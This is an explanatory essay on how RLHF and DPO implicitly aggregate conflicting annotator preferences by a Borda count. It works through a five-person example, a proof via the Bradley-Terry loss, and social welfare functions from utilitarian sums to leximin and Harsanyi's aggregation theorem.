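# Aggregating conflicting human preferences for AI: Borda counts and social welfare functions

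## What does it mean to combine conflicting preferences into one?

Preference aggregation means combining several people's preferences into one collective preference or choice. In an election, for example, a voting rule turns voters' different opinions about the candidates into a winner. Social choice theory, the field that studies such rules, took shape in eighteenth-century France and now draws in economists, political scientists, philosophers and computer scientists. It is also relevant to artificial intelligence, because developers train a single language model on many people's conflicting judgements about which answers are better. Some rule has to settle those conflicts, whether or not anyone chose it.

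### How judgements reach the model

The standard training method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) breaks into three steps. First, developers take a language model already trained on a large amount of text, have it produce two answers to the same prompt, and ask a person, called the annotator, which is better. Second, they use many such comparisons to fit a reward model, a learned function that gives each answer to a prompt a single score, so that the answers annotators preferred tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. Third, they train the language model to produce answers that score well, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

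In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out that people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can describe it, so it makes sense to collect their judgements on examples and train a reward model to generalise from them. The model has to generalise beyond the few answers that annotators compared, to answers nobody has seen yet, and beyond a small pool of annotators, to everyone who will use the system.

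In an example from the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one user prefers a detailed answer that another finds too verbose. The reward model gives that answer one score, which cannot be right for both users. According to Conitzer and colleagues, RLHF methods assume that a true reward function exists and that people's preferences reflect it "up to noise". Halpern and colleagues point out that this assumption makes annotators interchangeable and treats a conflict between two of them as measurement error around a shared truth.

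Working from written principles shifts the disagreement from individual answers to the principles themselves. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles and a model judges answers against it, so fewer human comparisons are needed. But someone still has to decide who gets a say in the list and what to do when those people want different principles.

### Error and disagreement

Two annotators can give opposite labels because one of them made a mistake or because they want different things. Averaging can cancel out mistakes but not differences in what people want, at least not in the same sense. Most of the subject depends on this distinction.

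People may disagree because some of them make mistakes. If a question has a correct answer and each person independently gets it right with probability 0.6, a majority of five people is right about 68 per cent of the time, and a majority of 101 people about 98 per cent of the time. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, one of the two founders of voting theory, proved the general result, now called the jury theorem, that the probability of the majority being right approaches 1 as the group grows. The theorem assumes that people judge independently and are each more likely to be right than wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains that if people do worse than a coin toss, a bigger group is more reliably wrong, and if everyone copies a few opinion leaders, the crowd is no more reliable than a small number of independent people.

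Suppose 60 per cent of a population prefers long answers and the rest prefer short ones. Surveying more people only makes the estimate of that 60 per cent more precise. The other 40 per cent have not made a mistake for the majority to correct. It may still be sensible for a developer to choose long answers, but doing so means deciding whose preference prevails, which no amount of data can settle.

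In a dataset of comparisons, a mistaken label and a label that reflects a different preference look identical, because each conflicts with other labels. The pattern of disagreement can sometimes help tell them apart. Random mistakes should not correlate with who the annotator is, but *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) reports that demographic factors predicted a substantial part of the disagreement in DICES, a dataset of safety annotations. The paper itself studies expert ratings of mental-health AI. The experts disagreed even though their training might have been expected to produce a common standard, and the paper traces this to their different frameworks, meaning different views of what a safe answer is. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) draws a similar point from earlier work on language data, that labels may diverge because the text is ambiguous, because people interpret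 it differently, or because they hold different values.

Some reward-modelling methods already try to treat the two kinds of conflict separately. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) discards labels that contradict themselves and keeps differences of degree, as when two annotators both call the first answer good but one calls the second normal and the other calls it bad. This is reasonable, but those two annotators agree about which answer is better. If they had ranked the answers in opposite orders, neither label would contradict itself, so a check for logical consistency could not distinguish a mistake from a difference in values.

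Errors don't always average out either. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that many labels are not preferences, because people answer questions on which they have no opinion or make one up on the spot from cues in the question. In two RLHF datasets, they found that inconsistent answers leaned in a particular direction. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6 per cent of prompts, which would be very unlikely if those annotators' answers had been scattered evenly around everyone else's view. Inconsistency is an imperfect sign of having no opinion, since someone torn between two values might also answer differently on different days, but the result suggests that collecting more data may not remove these errors. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that we need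 to check whether the labels are preferences before asking how to combine them. Theories of aggregation don't cover this check, because they take the preferences as given.

### Rankings, utilities and two meanings of one term

In voting theory, the preferences that a rule combines are usually rankings, which put the options in order from best to worst. A ranking has to be complete, meaning that it orders any two different options, and transitive, meaning that a person who puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C. With three options and no ties, there are six possible rankings.

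Rankings don't show how much people care. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is for a person, so it measures how strong a preference is as well as its order. Suppose Ann's utility is 10 for a long answer and 9 for a short one, while Ben's is 2 for the long answer and 10 for the short one. A vote between them would tie. But if their utilities are on a common scale, Ben gains eight times as much from the short answer as Ann loses, so the short answer looks like the better choice for the pair.

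Kenneth Arrow, the economist whose 1951 work founded modern social choice theory, thought that adding one person's utility to another's made no sense, because nobody can say how strong one person's preference must be to make up for another's. So, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) recounts, his rules used only rankings. The economist Amartya Sen widened the framework in 1970 so that a rule could also use numerical measures of each person's welfare, together with an explicit assumption about which comparisons between people are meaningful.

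Because of this history, the term "social welfare function" has two meanings. Arrow used it for a rule that takes everyone's ranking and returns a collective ranking, and some machine learning texts follow him, including *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford online textbook. In the other sense, the function takes everyone's utilities and returns one number for how well society does. The best-known example is the sum of the utilities, while other functions give more weight to people who are badly off. From here on, "social welfare function" has the second meaning. The Borda count, the voting rule that matters most for RLHF, is a social welfare function only in Arrow's sense, because it uses rankings rather than utilities.

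### Five people, three answers

Two reasonable rules for combining preferences can disagree even in a small example. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) gives one about favourite colours, adapted here to three answers, A, B and C, to the same prompt. Two people rank A first, C second and B last. Three people rank B first, A second and C last.

The Borda count gives each answer points based on its position in each person's ranking. With three answers, a person's first choice gets 2 points, the second gets 1 and the last gets 0. The answer with the most total points wins.

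| Answer | Points from the two people | Points from the three people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 + 2 | 1 + 1 + 1 | 7 |
| B | 0 + 0 | 2 + 2 + 2 | 6 |
| C | 1 + 1 | 0 + 0 + 0 | 2 |

So A wins. But three of the five people prefer B to A, and the same three prefer B to C. That makes B the Condorcet winner, meaning that a majority prefers it to each of the other answers in pairwise comparisons. C can't win under either rule, because all five people prefer A to it.

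Answer A comes out ahead of B, even though three of the five people prefer B, because the Borda count depends on how far apart the two are in each ranking. The two people who prefer A place C in between, so each gives A two points more than B, for a total of four. The three people who prefer B place A directly below it, so each gives B one point more, for a total of three. The Borda count in effect treats a wide gap in a ranking as a stronger preference, which it may be, but the gap may also be an accident of C being on the list.

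The same totals follow from counting votes in pairs. Answer A gets two votes against B and five against C, seven in all. B gets three against each competitor, six in all, and C gets none against A and two against B. Each answer is in ten such votes (five people, two competitors), so dividing its total by ten gives the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers it to a randomly drawn competitor. This is its Borda score: 0.7 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.2 for C. The probability form is more useful for language models because annotators compare a few pairs of answers rather than ranking every answer the model could give. Under idealised conditions, a reward model trained on pairwise comparisons ranks answers by their Borda scores, so a system trained on these five people's preferences would lean towards A.

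Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda argued about this in the eighteenth century. Condorcet gave a similar example in 1785, with 81 voters, in which one candidate beats each rival head to head but another gets more Borda points, 109 to 101. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* calls the debate unsettled. Borda's modern defenders include Donald Saari and Michael Dummett, and Condorcet's include Mathias Risse and Steven Brams.

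There are other rules besides these two. Conitzer and colleagues give a case with 23 voters and three options in which three rules pick three different winners from the same votes. The Borda count puts C first. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, puts A first. Ranked pairs, which follows the majority's preference between each pair of options, puts B first. When those majority preferences form a cycle, as they do here, ranked pairs drops the one with the narrowest margin.

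If either A or B were factually correct, we could compare rules by how often they select the correct answer. Matters of taste or value have no such test, so a defence of A or B as the preference of the five people has to appeal to something else. Maura-Rivero and colleagues argue that because most people want B, a system that returns A represents the group poorly. In A's defence, nobody ranks it last, while two of the five people rank B last. Halpern and colleagues say the Borda count characteristically tends to select this kind of compromise, one that no group strongly objects to. They also report the standard complaint that it rewards blandness.

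Both arguments depend on a guess about how strongly people hold their preferences, which the rankings don't show. Perhaps the two people who put B last find it offensive, and the three who put it first would hardly notice if they got A instead. Then A seems the better answer for the group. But if the three badly need the information in B and the two only mildly dislike its tone, the case for B is much stronger. The five rankings, and every comparison an annotator would have recorded, are the same in both cases.

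## Why does training on pairwise comparisons amount to a Borda count?

A few lines of calculus show that, under ideal conditions, a reward model's scores follow the Borda order because of the formula that connects scores to comparisons.

### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each answer to a prompt has a score, r, and that the chance of a person preferring answer y to answer z depends only on the difference between their scores:

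$$P(y \succ z) = \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}$$

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference in scores into a probability. If two answers have equal scores, each wins half the time. An answer that leads by 1 wins 73 per cent of the time, and one that leads by 3 wins 95 per cent of the time. Since only differences matter, adding 10 to every score would not change these probabilities, so we can set one score to zero for convenience.

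Developers choose the scores by minimising a loss, a number for how badly the model fits the labels. For a comparison in which the annotator preferred y⁺ to y⁻, the loss is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(y^+) - r(y^-)\big)$$

The loss for each comparison is close to zero if the model gave the annotator's choice a high probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. Minimising the total loss over the dataset means finding the scores that make the observed labels most probable.

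*Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) notes that under the model, an answer that more than half of people prefer to another must have the higher score. If the model described the population correctly, the scores, the pairwise majorities and the Borda count would therefore all give the same order.

But no set of scores can exactly match the preferences of the five people from the first section, two of whom rank the answers A, C, B and three B, A, C. Three of the five prefer B to A, and the same three prefer B to C, so B's score would have to be about 0.41 above both A's and C's. A and C would then be tied, but all five people prefer A to C. Any scores that training produces must therefore be wrong about some of the pairs, and the theorem specifies which scores it produces.

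### The proof

The version in the survey by Halpern and colleagues covers a single prompt and assumes we know the share P(y ≻ z) of people who prefer y to z for each pair of answers. Each answer has its own score, which training can set to any value. Developers draw the pairs they show to annotators from a comparison pool, which consists of the answers and their frequencies.

Consider one pair and write t for the difference r(y) − r(z). A share P of the labels favours y and the rest favour z, so the average loss on this pair is

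$$-P \log \sigma(t) - (1 - P)\log \sigma(-t)$$

and its derivative with respect to t is simply σ(t) − P, the predicted chance that y wins minus the actual one. If we raise y's score slightly, every pair that contains y contributes a term like this. At the minimum these terms have to average out to zero, since otherwise moving y's score would reduce the loss further. So for every answer y,

$$\text{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[P(y \succ z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)\big]$$

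where the average is over competitors z drawn from the pool. The left side is the Borda score by definition, and the right side is the answer's average predicted chance of winning. The model can be wrong about any particular pair, but its errors about each answer have to cancel out.

It remains to show that a higher Borda score means a higher r. Take the function f(t) = 𝔼_z[σ(t − r(z))], the average chance of winning for an answer with score t. Each term rises as t rises, so f does too. The equation above says that Borda(y) = f(r(y)), with the same f for every answer, so one answer has a higher Borda score than another exactly when it has a higher r. (For f to be the same, we have to count an answer drawn against itself as a tie. In the example this doesn't affect the order.)

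The proof requires only that developers fit the Bradley-Terry model's formula by minimising its loss, so it holds even if the model is not true of anyone. The fitted scores follow the Borda order even when people's combined preferences form cycles.

### The five people again

If annotators see all three pairs equally often and C's score is set to 0, the best fit gives A a score of about 1.55 and B about 1.24.

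| Comparison | People who prefer the first answer | Fitted prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 40% | 58% |
| A against C | 100% | 82% |
| B against C | 60% | 78% |

Every prediction is off by about 18 percentage points. The model overestimates how often A beats B and underestimates how often A beats C, and these errors cancel, so A's average stays at its Borda score of 0.7. The model predicts that B beats A 42 per cent of the time and beats C 78 per cent of the time, which averages to B's Borda score of 0.6.

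So the fitted model ranks A and B in the opposite order from the majority, and collecting more labels wouldn't correct this. A developer who checked only whether the scores had converged would miss the error.

### From chess to hidden context

In the late 1920s, the mathematician Ernst Zermelo wanted to measure the strength of chess players who had not all played each other equally often. He introduced the formula now named after Bradley and Terry, who published it independently in 1952. As Glickman explains in *Introductory note to 1928*, Zermelo also proved that if every player meets every other equally often, ranking the players by total wins gives the same order as ranking them by fitted strength. If we treat each game as one person's vote between two answers, an answer's total wins are its Borda points.

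Zermelo's version applies to any tournament results, so in a balanced design the fitted order matches the sample's Borda order even when the sample is small. Unlimited data only ensures that the sample matches the population. In the example, if we asked 20 randomly drawn people about each pair, B would finish ahead of A by chance a little under one time in five.

The result also needs the best scores to be finite. The mathematician Lester Ford, who rederived part of Zermelo's work in 1957, gave a condition for this. For every way of dividing the players into two groups, someone in each group must have beaten someone in the other. Our example meets this condition because, although C never beats A, it sometimes beats B, and B sometimes beats A. If all five people preferred B to C as well, C would never win and its best score would be minus infinity.

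Glickman also reports a 1963 result by Bühlmann and Huber. Among models in which the chance of winning depends on a difference in scores, Zermelo's is the only one for which total wins and fitted scores always give the same ranking. With a different S-shaped curve, such as the normal curve that Louis Thurstone used in the 1920s, the derivative would no longer be the difference between predicted and actual wins. The Borda count therefore comes from a particular modelling convention rather than from pairwise comparisons themselves.

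According to Halpern and colleagues, the early authors all assumed that the Bradley-Terry model had generated the preferences. They credit *Relationships between Borda voting and Zermelo ranking* (Anderson, Dandurova and colleagues, 2009) with the version of the theorem closest to the one above. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) then restated the theorem for RLHF in terms of hidden context, which is anything that affects an annotator's judgement but is not given to the reward model.

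Labels can vary with who the annotator is, but Siththaranjan and colleagues also count passing errors of judgement, circumstances such as the day of the week, and the instructions the annotator was following. In HH-RLHF, a public dataset from the AI company Anthropic, half the labels record which answer is more helpful and half record which is less harmful. A single reward model trained on all of them combines the two criteria by Borda count, as if they were two groups of voters. The theorem depends only on the overall share of labels that favour each answer, so a label given through inattention affects the score in the same way as one given from moral conviction.

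Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on the squared scores to guarantee that the scores are finite. The proof still holds because the penalty adds a term that also rises with the answer's score.

### From scores to the trained system

In the last step of RLHF, developers train the language model on these scores, with a penalty for leaving the original model. If π(y) is the probability that the trained model gives answer y and π_base(y) is the probability under the original model, the objective is

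$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(y)\big] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

Here KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and a larger β means a weaker penalty. If training reaches the optimum, the solution is

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

In words, take each answer's original probability, multiply it by e^{βr(y)}, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to 1.

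If the original model gives A, B and C a third of the time each and β is 1, the trained model gives A 51 per cent of the time, B 38 per cent and C 11 per cent. With β at 5, A rises to 82 per cent and C almost disappears. The reward model scores A only 0.31 above B, but weak penalties magnify small gaps. Halpern and colleagues warn that they also magnify any flaw in how the scores combine people's preferences.

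The result also depends on the original model. Suppose it gives B 60 per cent of the time and the other two answers 20 per cent each, with the same scores and β at 1. After training, B is still the most common answer at 65 per cent, and A is at only 29 per cent. But A's probability has grown by 46 per cent and B's by only 8 per cent. The Borda order controls how much training raises or lowers each answer's probability relative to the original model, but it doesn't directly determine which answer users will see most.

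Maura-Rivero and colleagues doubt that the penalty protects people from a bad aggregation rule. It holds the system somewhere between the Borda winner and the pretrained model, but the pretrained model reflects what text is likely, which isn't necessarily what anyone wants.

### Direct preference optimization

Many developers skip the reward model and use direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023 to train the language model on the comparisons directly. It might seem to escape the theorem, since there are no scores to put in Borda order. But *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) sets out the algebra that connects the two methods. We can turn the closed-form solution around and solve for the score:

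$$r(y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y)} + \text{constant}$$

The constant is the same for every answer to the prompt, so it cancels when we take a difference. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss and adjusts the language model's probabilities to minimise it. (Papers on DPO usually write β for what is 1/β here.)

DPO still uses scores but expresses them as changes in probability. If the language model can give each answer any probability, minimising the DPO loss is the same problem as before, so the theorem still holds. The answers whose probability grows most relative to the original model have the highest Borda scores.

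DPO preserves only the order of the Borda scores, so the textbook chapter *Aggregation* goes too far when it says that DPO raises answers in proportion to them. In the example with equal starting probabilities and β = 1, training multiplies A's probability by 1.54 and C's by 0.33, a ratio of 4.7, while the ratio of their Borda scores is 3.5. The chapter also lists a correct Bradley-Terry model as a condition for the link, but as proved above, this is unnecessary when every answer has a free score.

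*Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* shows that the comparisons determine only a ratio between the strength of the penalty and the noisiness of the annotators. The size of these shifts therefore has no natural unit until someone fixes a scale for the rewards, and it shouldn't be read as a measure of how much people care.

### How much of this survives in practice?

The theorem assumes unlimited data, a score for each answer that can be set independently, and a known comparison pool. Real training violates all three assumptions, though I don't think the violations are equally serious.

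Real datasets contain only a sparse sample of the possible comparisons. The resulting sampling error makes the estimated Borda order noisier, but doesn't by itself make training follow a different rule.

The lack of free scores is a bigger departure. A reward model scores every answer with the same set of parameters, so adjusting them to fit one answer changes the scores of others. The errors for each answer therefore no longer have to cancel separately, and the fitted order can differ from Borda's. It can even rank one answer below another that everybody likes less, which voting theorists would reject.

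The proof works with any frequencies in the pool, but the Borda scores depend on them. *Aggregation* points out that annotation pipelines may oversample longer or more controversial answers, and that different groups of annotators may label different pairs. The rule is then a weighted Borda count with weights that nobody chose and that may not have been recorded.

Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent systems reduce each pair's labels to a majority verdict before fitting, which replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule. The Copeland rule scores each option by the number of majority contests it wins.

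Siththaranjan and colleagues checked the theorem in a simulation, and the fitted scores closely followed the Borda scores. But the answers in the simulation were numbers between 0 and 1, which are very different from language. For a deployed system, I would treat the Borda count as the best first guess about how training handles disagreement, and expect the details to differ.

### Consensus or blandness

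The simulation also illustrates what the Borda count rewards. Below 0.8, an answer's utility equaled its number for everyone. From 0.8 upwards, a hidden coin flip made the utility either twice the number or zero, so the average still equaled the number. The answer 0.9 therefore has a higher average utility than 0.75. But calculating the Borda scores from this set-up gives 0.85 for the answer 0.75 and only 0.5 for the answer 0.9. The answer 0.9 scores lower because it beats nearly everything when the coin lands one way and almost nothing when it lands the other.

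In a Borda count, an answer that most people rank first can still lose if the rest rank it low, because a first place is worth only one step more than a second. Suppose there are ten answers, and 80 per cent of people rank answer X first while the other 20 per cent rank it last. Everyone ranks answer Y first or second. X has a Borda score of 0.8. Y beats at least eight of its nine competitors in every ranking, so its score is at least 8/9, or about 0.89, and it wins even though four out of five people prefer X. To beat an answer that everybody ranks second, X would need more than 8/9 of the first places if everyone else still ranked it last.

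Halpern and colleagues describe this as favouring breadth of acceptability over depth of support, which makes the winner a consensus choice. If a single system must answer everyone's questions about religion or abortion, a developer might reasonably want an answer that all sides can accept, and be glad that 80 per cent support was not enough to impose X on people who rank it last.

The complaint about blandness is clearest for a poem or a joke. The most distinctive attempts are likely to be loved by some people and hated by others, and the Borda count ranks them below something that nobody minds. I find this objection persuasive for creative work, where a reader who dislikes one poem loses little and can ask for another. It is weaker where the people who rank the chosen option last could be seriously harmed by it.

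A reward model can't distinguish an answer that half of people rank first and half rank last from one that everyone ranks exactly in the middle. Both have a Borda score of 0.5, and the model retains only this score after training.

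## What do social welfare functions count as a good collective outcome?

Collecting utilities instead of rankings doesn't by itself distinguish a divisive answer from one that everyone finds acceptable. Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, give an example in which half the population has utilities of 1, 1/2 and 0 for answers A, B and C, and the other half has 0, 1/2 and 1. The three answers tie on both average utility and Borda score. B stands out only if the distribution of utility across people matters, and choosing a social welfare function means deciding whether it does.

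Economists once treated social welfare as a sum of utilities. According to John Harsanyi's *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), they abandoned this idea after critics objected to its method, and Abram Bergson proposed allowing any function, with a form that depends on the ethical judgements of whoever uses it. Three forms have since become standard.

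### Sum, product and minimum

For n people with utilities u₁ to uₙ, they are

$$W_{\text{utilitarian}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i, \qquad W_{\text{Nash}} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} u_i, \qquad W_{\text{egalitarian}} = \min_i u_i$$

Utilitarian welfare counts a unit of utility the same whoever receives it. Nash welfare weighs changes in utility proportionally, so doubling one person's utility makes up for halving another's. Egalitarian welfare depends only on the worst-off person. If two answers tie on that person's utility, a refinement called leximin compares the second-worst-off, then the third, until the answers differ.

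The first three are all members, or limits, of one family, the power means:

$$M_p(u) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

With p = 1 this is the ordinary average, which gives the same order as the sum. As p approaches 0, each term uᵖ is roughly 1 + p log u, so the whole expression approaches the exponential of the average logarithm. That is the nth root of the product, which gives the Nash order. As p falls towards minus infinity, the smallest utility dominates the sum and the expression approaches the minimum. (For p at or below 0, all utilities have to be positive.)

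A small gain for one person raises the power mean in proportion to that person's uᵖ⁻¹. At p = 1, this factor is the same for everyone. At p = 0, a small gain for a person with utility 1 counts ten times as much as the same gain for a person with utility 10, and at p = −1 it counts a hundred times as much. A lower p therefore gives more priority to the worse-off. Prioritarianism is the philosophical view that the worse-off should receive some extra weight, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates it with values of p between 0 and 1.

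Leximin doesn't belong to the family because it isn't continuous, meaning that a tiny change in someone's utility can reverse its ranking. It ranks utilities of 1 and 100 above utilities of 1 and 2, but lowering the 1 in the first pair by any amount reverses the ranking. In *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Blackorby and Bossert (2004) list continuity as the only one of their basic conditions that leximin fails.

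### Three sets of utilities behind the same rankings

The table gives three sets of utilities that fit the rankings of the five people in the running example. Each of the last three columns shows A's welfare followed by B's, and leaves out C, which never wins.

| | The two people | The three people | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | A 10, C 5, B 0 | B 10, A 8, C 0 | 44, 30 | 51,200, 0 | 8, 0 |
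| Case 2 | A 10, C 9, B 8 | B 10, A 1, C 0 | 23, 46 | 100, 64,000 | 1, 8 |
| Case 3 | A 10, C 2, B 1 | B 10, A 3, C 0 | 29, 32 | 2,700, 1,000 | 3, 1 |

In Case 1, the two people get nothing from B, while the three are nearly as happy with A as with their favourite, so all three functions pick A. In Case 2, the two barely care and the three care a lot, so all three functions pick B. The Borda count still picks A in Case 2 because the rankings haven't changed, so it disagrees with all three functions there.

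In Case 3, the welfare functions disagree with each other. Moving from A to B raises the utility of the three people by 7 each and lowers that of the two by 9 each, a net gain of 3, so B has the higher sum. But it leaves those two people with a utility of 1, and A has both the higher product and the higher minimum. A little concern for the worse-off is enough to rank A above B, since A overtakes B once p falls below about 0.52, roughly halfway from the utilitarian average to Nash welfare.

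### What has to be comparable between people?

All of this arithmetic assumes that one person's 10 can be compared with another's. Amartya Sen's framework makes that assumption explicit. For any way of measuring utility, some changes alter the numbers without changing what they represent, like switching from centimetres to inches. A welfare function that uses only the information the numbers represent must rank outcomes the same way before and after such a change.

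Suppose the two people in Case 3 had answered on a scale from 0 to 100, so that all their numbers were ten times as large. A now has the higher sum, by 209 to 50. B now has the higher minimum, by 10 to 3, because the two people no longer look worst off. Both products grow by a factor of 100, so A still has the higher product. If the difference in scale was only notation, the rankings by sum and by minimum have both changed for no reason.

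Adding 5 to everyone's original utilities doesn't change which option is best by the sum or the minimum, but it makes B the best by the product, by 121,500 to 115,200. Taking the square root of every original utility instead leaves the ranking by the minimum unchanged, but it makes A narrowly the best by the sum.

| Welfare function | Changes that never alter its order | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
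| Utilitarian | One positive multiplier for everyone, plus any constant for each person | A common unit, so that differences are comparable |
| Nash | Any positive multiplier for each person | A meaningful zero for each person, but no common unit |
| Egalitarian and leximin | Any increasing transformation, the same for everyone | Comparable levels |
| Other power means | One positive multiplier for everyone | A common unit and a meaningful zero, so that ratios are comparable |

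Nash welfare therefore does not need a common unit, but it does need a zero point, because proportional changes in utility depend on where zero is. In Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining, zero is what each side gets if the talks fail. For a language model, zero could be what each person gets if the system declines to answer. But then anyone who prefers no answer to answer B has a negative utility for B, and the product of people's utilities is no longer a sensible measure of welfare, since two negative numbers multiply to a positive one.

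Sen proved in 1970 that measuring the strength of each person's preferences separately doesn't remove the need to compare people. If each person's scale can be stretched and shifted independently, Case 1 and Case 2 contain the same information about A and B. Multiplying the two people's utilities by 0.2 and adding 8, then multiplying the three people's by 4.5 and subtracting 35, turns the first case into the second. A rule that compares A and B using only this information must rank them the same way in both cases. Blackorby and Bossert give the general result that, without comparisons between people, no rule for ordering lists of utilities can both treat everyone alike and rank an outcome higher when it is better for everyone.

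They also report a 1978 theorem by Deschamps and Gevers about which rules are possible when levels and differences of welfare are comparable between people but no zero point is meaningful. Suppose there are at least three people, and a rule treats them alike, counts helping someone without harming anyone as an improvement, and ignores people whom a choice doesn't affect. Suppose also that when two people's interests conflict, the rule doesn't always favor the one who will be better off either way. Then the rule must either be leximin or rank outcomes by the sum of welfare, except perhaps when sums tie. This rules out everything between those extremes, including Nash welfare. Roberts (2006), in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*, treats this kind of result as a limitation of Sen's approach, because even with comparable levels and differences the feasible rules have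 to ignore a range of distributional issues.

### Can anyone make these comparisons?

The economist Lionel Robbins argued influentially in 1932 that comparing utilities between people has no scientific meaning, because we can observe our own satisfaction but not anyone else's. Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replies that people make such comparisons whenever they give a spare concert ticket to the friend who would enjoy it most. He argues that we estimate another person's utility from their circumstances, their personal characteristics and what we know of the psychology that connects the two. These estimates will often be wrong, particularly across cultures, but that does not make them meaningless.

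Harsanyi admits that it is sometimes hard to compare different people's satisfaction. If a group of people claim to get great joy from an esoteric form of abstract art that no one else enjoys, outsiders may be unable to tell whether they really do. He thinks the ordinary pleasures and calamities of life are much easier to compare. By that standard, it looks feasible to compare the harm one reader suffers from bad medical advice with another reader's mild dislike of its tone, but it may not be feasible to compare two readers' delight in different poems.

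According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, comparing people's utilities is hardest to justify if utility is a private feeling and easier if it is something like access to resources. If utility is the satisfaction of desires, we could solve the unit problem by stipulation, giving everyone's best outcome the same number and everyone's worst outcome the same number. In Case 2, for example, this would stretch the two people's utilities from a range of 8 to 10 to a range of 0 to 10. B's lead would shrink from 46 against 23 to 30 against about 23, because the stretched numbers no longer show that those two people barely care which option wins.

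In *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Ng defends comparing happiness between people, using the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. Counting these increments gives everyone's happiness a unit. This still assumes that one person's smallest noticeable increment matters as much as another's, which a sceptic could deny for someone who makes unusually fine distinctions.

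People who doubt that units of utility can be compared between people might prefer the egalitarian function, which only compares levels. But Harsanyi points out that anyone who compares levels between people, and thinks differences are meaningful within a single life, must also accept comparisons of differences between people. Suppose Ann and Ben are equally well off today and will be equally well off, at a higher level, tomorrow. Then they gain the same amount, so a difference in Ann's utility can be compared with one in Ben's.

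### Harsanyi's theorem

Even if utilities are comparable, adding them rather than multiplying them still needs a justification. Greaves observes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that the classical utilitarians gave almost none. Harsanyi offered an argument based on choices under risk in his 1955 aggregation theorem.

The theorem uses lotteries, such as a 50 per cent chance of answer A and a 50 per cent chance of answer B. If a person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, which require several kinds of consistency, we can assign each outcome a number such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected number. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved this in the 1940s, and the numbers are called von Neumann-Morgenstern (VNM) utilities. For example, if the two people are indifferent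 between C for certain and a coin toss between A and B, C's VNM utility for each of them is halfway between those of A and B.

In Greaves's statement, the theorem has three premises:

1. Each person's ranking of lotteries satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
2. The overall ranking of lotteries, from society's point of view, satisfies them too.
3. If two lotteries are equally good for everyone, they are equally good overall. If one is at least as good for everyone and better for someone, it is better overall. (This is a Pareto principle.)

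It follows that the overall ranking goes by the expected value of a weighted sum of people's VNM utilities, with positive weights.

In the main step of the proof, the third premise implies that the overall value V of a lottery can depend only on how good it is for each person, so V = F(U₁, …, Uₙ), where Uᵢ is person i's expected utility. If a fair coin decides between two lotteries, each person's expected utility becomes the average of the two original values, by the first premise, and so does V, by the second. F of an average must therefore equal the average of F's values. Only a weighted sum plus a constant has this property, and the Pareto principle makes the weights positive.

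The minimum fails this test. Suppose a coin toss gives one of two people 10 and the other 0. Each has an expected utility of 5, so the toss is worth 5 if we apply the minimum to expectations. But whichever way the coin lands, somebody ends up with 0, so the toss is worth 0 if we apply the minimum to outcomes.

An egalitarian can reject a premise rather than give up the minimum. If those two people could choose between the coin toss and a certain 4.9 each, both would prefer the toss, so the Pareto principle requires it, even though it is sure to leave one with everything and the other with nothing. Greaves notes that people who value equality for its own sake have a principled reason to reject the Pareto principle for lotteries. Others object that the principle relies on people's factual beliefs as well as their tastes. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two men both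 want to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning, so their agreement is poor evidence that the duel is a good idea.

The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. In Cases 1 and 2, C is halfway between A and B for both people, so they would make the same choices between lotteries in both cases. Their VNM utilities don't show whether the gap between A and B is 10 units or 2, but the option with the highest sum differs between the cases. Greaves accepts this criticism and concludes that Harsanyi established at most a weighted utilitarianism. Other theorists get equal weights by adding a condition that the ranking treat people alike.

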